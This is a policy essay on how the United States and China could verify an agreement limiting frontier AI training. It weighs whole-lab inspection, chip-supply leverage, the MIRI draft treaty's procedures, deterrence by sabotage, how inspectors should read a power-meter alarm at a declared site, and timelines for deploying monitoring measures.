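David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, believes that China would cheat and the United States would not find out. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, according to the Associated Press. His argument is strongest when applied to secret sites, because American engineers could speak to inspectors or journalists much more freely than Chinese engineers could.

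But Sacks may be asking for more certainty than the bargain needs. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a run immediately, then with the scores in the table, Washington would do better to sign than to race unless it thought China was more than 91% likely to cheat. If being cheated is worth −100 instead of 0, that figure falls to 23%. So Sacks's conclusion depends on both how often inspectors would fail and how disastrous he thinks second place would be.

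Choussat and Khoja argue that verification is possible through whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies and could read their messages, code, work logs and records of chip use. Many companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, so inspectors could use existing systems and have AI agents search the records. Inspectors could also examine the jobs that use the most compute, limit how long AI agents work unsupervised, and allow further training only for approved subjects such as medicine. Whole-lab inspection would cover automated AI research, which a cap on FLOP does not.

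Whole-lab inspection would let Chinese inspectors learn how OpenAI trains its models. Choussat and Khoja reply that a determined state can steal these secrets anyway, but inspectors would see nearly all of the company's work, while a spy usually sees only part of it. Inspectors might also read about unpatched software flaws that OpenAI's models had found. This kind of inspection is plausible in an emergency, but Anthropic and Moonshot would both fight it in ordinary times.

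### Chip supplies as leverage

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that Washington should be ready to push for a mutual deal by threatening to throttle China's AI development.

In the payoff table, a successful threat makes racing less attractive to China. If China's score for a mutual race falls from 3 to 1, a 29% chance of detection is enough to deter it from cheating, down from 40%. The United States can back such a threat with its lead in AI chips. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* says that Huawei would reportedly make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year, less than 1% of the computing capacity its American competitors produce.

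But China can retaliate. Kyle Chan of Brookings points out in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that Beijing can restrict rare earths, which weapons makers need, and that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. The threat is also weaker if China doesn't want the chips. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Beijing's drive for its own chip supply long predates the American restrictions, and NDTV reports that China has avoided Nvidia's H200 to develop its own industry. Smuggling and rented chips weaken the threat further, as The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) explains.

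A threat also has to come with an offer to withdraw it. Washington tightened its rule on rented chips in November 2026 without publicly asking for a limit on training in return, so Beijing had no concession to make. Amodei's plan has the same weakness. If the controls stay in place whatever China does, they can slow its developers but can't persuade its government to sign an agreement.

Salib's proposal could also fail on the American side if officials came to believe that throttling would win the race. They would then score racing above 6 and lose interest in the deal that the threat was meant to produce. The proposal is therefore most likely to work if Washington names in advance the restrictions it would relax and the inspections it wants in exchange. Chips sold under such a deal would have to go to declared sites, where inspectors could count them.

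### From a query to withdrawal

The MIRI draft gives the most detail on what should happen after an alarm. It proposes an Executive Council as the highest body, whose only members at first are the United States and China. A technical body does the daily work, but either country can veto its decisions.

| Step | Time allowed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Query to the suspected country | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain | Any member country |
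| Special visit | Access within 24 hours of the Council's call | Both Council members |
| Finding of a violation | No deadline | Both Council members |
| More monitoring, surrender of chips, or a call for sanctions | No deadline | Both Council members |
| Sabotage, seizure of chips or military action | Last resort, except in emergencies | Any member country |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice | The country that leaves |

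The draft allows up to 20 special visits a year in each country. During the 24 hours before a visit, officials from another country may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. Both the inspected country and the country that requested the visit must approve the inspectors.

Because the Council needs consensus, China and the United States could each block visits to their own sites. It would be better to make the 20 visits a quota that the host can't refuse and require consensus only for extra ones. The draft reduces the problem a little by letting both countries run their own verification and see everything the technical body receives, so a country that vetoed a visit couldn't hide a failed check from the other.

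The consensus rule also applies to findings and sanctions, so the accused country could veto both. But the draft lets a single country attack a suspected project if it has credible evidence, and the Council reviews the attack only afterwards. This leaves few options between asking questions and using force. Two governments that wanted the agreement to survive would need milder responses that either could take alone, such as suspending its own chip sales or claiming extra visits after an unanswered query.

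The draft's withdrawal terms are much harsher than those of most arms treaties. A departing country would have to give up or disable every cluster larger than 16 H100s, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment, and the others could still attack it if it resumed dangerous work. Scher and colleagues intend these terms to stop one country's departure from setting off a race. But a government that might want to leave someday would probably not sign a treaty with these terms, and a powerful one could ignore them. A more acceptable rule would keep inspectors in place during the notice period, so that the other countries could see whether they needed to start racing again.

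### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A rival idea, often called mutual assured AI malfunction, requires no agreement. Each government threatens to sabotage any project that looks likely to give the other a decisive advantage. Choussat and Khoja treat this as the fallback if a country refuses inspectors. They mention corrupting a run's training data, attacking chips with malware and sabotaging key suppliers.

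In the payoff table, sabotage lowers the payoff for a cheat who is caught. If that payoff is 0 instead of 3, a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. Nobody has to negotiate or host an inspector. There are also precedents. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet program to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

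But China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons with which it could retaliate. The MIRI draft asks countries not to treat a measured attack as a provocation, which would be hard for a government whose data centre has just been bombed. Choussat and Khoja themselves warn that retaliatory sabotage could escalate into a broader conflict.

A government that relies on sabotage still needs verification, because it has to know that a project exists and what it is for. Inspectors can resolve a false alarm by visiting the site, but without them it could lead to an attack on a data center that was only answering customers' questions. Deterrence by sabotage is therefore more dangerous when monitoring is poor, which is also when governments are most likely to depend on it.

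### An alarm that could be a fault or a hidden run

Suppose China has declared a site with 100,000 H100s and promised that it runs only inference. The inspectors' meter on the building's power supply then detects a regular one-second cycle, which could come from training.

In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a day-long test of this kind raised three false alarms in 2,000 honest days and caught 87% of the runs with the best disguise. If the inspectors believed beforehand that such a site had a hidden run on one day in 1,000, the alarm raises the probability to about 37%. An innocent cause is still more likely. A second alarm the next day would add little, because a damaged meter or a regular batch of documents would trigger it again. The inspectors need different kinds of evidence:

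| Check | Faulty meter | Honest batch job | Hidden run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meters on the racks | No beat | Beat on the racks doing the job | Beat on many racks |
| Pausing the declared job for ten minutes | Beat continues | Beat stops | Beat may stop, if the operator pauses the run too |
| Re-running a sample of declared work | Results match | Results match | False records, or chip-hours with no records |

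Washington sends a query on the day of the alarm. Under the MIRI deadlines, China has five days to explain, and inspectors can enter on day 6 if the Council agrees at once. By then, a training run that began on the day of the alarm would be a fifth complete. Washington should therefore ask China to switch off the affected racks until the inspectors arrive. If the chips at the site cost $3 billion and last five years, shutting all of them down wastes about $1.6 million of their value a day. The operator would also have to move its customers elsewhere, so the two sides should agree in advance who pays if the alarm is false.

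If the rack meters show nothing, the inspectors replace the building meter and both sides record a fault. If the cause is a legitimate batch job, they add it to their recordings of permitted work. If the re-run shows that the records are false and the operator can't account for the chips, they report a violation.

In the hardest case, the heartbeat signal stops on day 4 and two days of logs are missing. The operator blames a failed disk. This could be true, but the operator could also have stopped a secret training run and copied the weights to a few hard drives before anyone searched the vehicles.

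The inspectors should report the two days as unexplained rather than as a violation. They can still calculate how much training the gap could hide. In two days, 100,000 H100s can do about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the limit is 10²⁶, that is 7% of the largest permitted run, and the agreement can survive if the inspectors count the whole amount as training, install more meters and visit more often. A lower limit leaves less room for honest accidents. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴, the missing days could hide a run seven times the limit, and Washington would have to decide whether to believe that the disk failed by accident.

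### What could start first

The methods that rely mostly on people could begin soonest. Choussat and Khoja say that whole-lab inspection needs no new technology and could start quickly within a country after a political shock, though they don't say how many weeks it would take. Scher and colleagues would keep inspectors at data centres continuously, or have chips switched off, until remote monitoring is reliable. Their 120-day deadline for moving chips into declared sites is a treaty requirement, not a forecast of how long the move would take.

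| When | What could start | Who makes the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Soon after a decision, possibly within weeks | Inspectors inside known AI companies | Choussat and Khoja, without a number |
| Soon after a decision, possibly within weeks | Confirming that declared chips are switched off | Scher and colleagues, without a number |
| Within 120 days of entry into force | A register of all clusters above 16 H100s, which then move to declared sites | Scher and colleagues |
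| Several months | A first set of devices outside the chips | Harack and colleagues |
| Less than 2 years | Joint monitoring of doors and fences | Scher and Thiergart |
| 1 to 3 years | Secure processors added to existing servers | Scher and Thiergart |
| 2 to 5 years | New secure chips in place of most old ones | Scher and Thiergart |

In the first weeks, governments would learn what known companies were doing but almost nothing about hidden sites. Meanwhile, they could ask chipmakers for sales records and compare them with the declared sites. Each government could also try lab inspections on its own companies first. China would have to change its rules to do this because, as Poe Zhao told The Indian Express, they give outside evaluators no continuing role during training.

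Over the next year or two, engineers could concentrate on checking inference. Harack and colleagues note that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether countries can verify it, so waiting for an agreement before building the equipment could delay both.

New chips should come last, because they take the longest and raise the most suspicion. They could eventually make withdrawal from an agreement less dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or switches that let each side permanently shut down the other's clusters. But these switches would also let either government cripple the other's AI industry during a crisis over Taiwan, so neither is likely to accept them while such a crisis seems possible.
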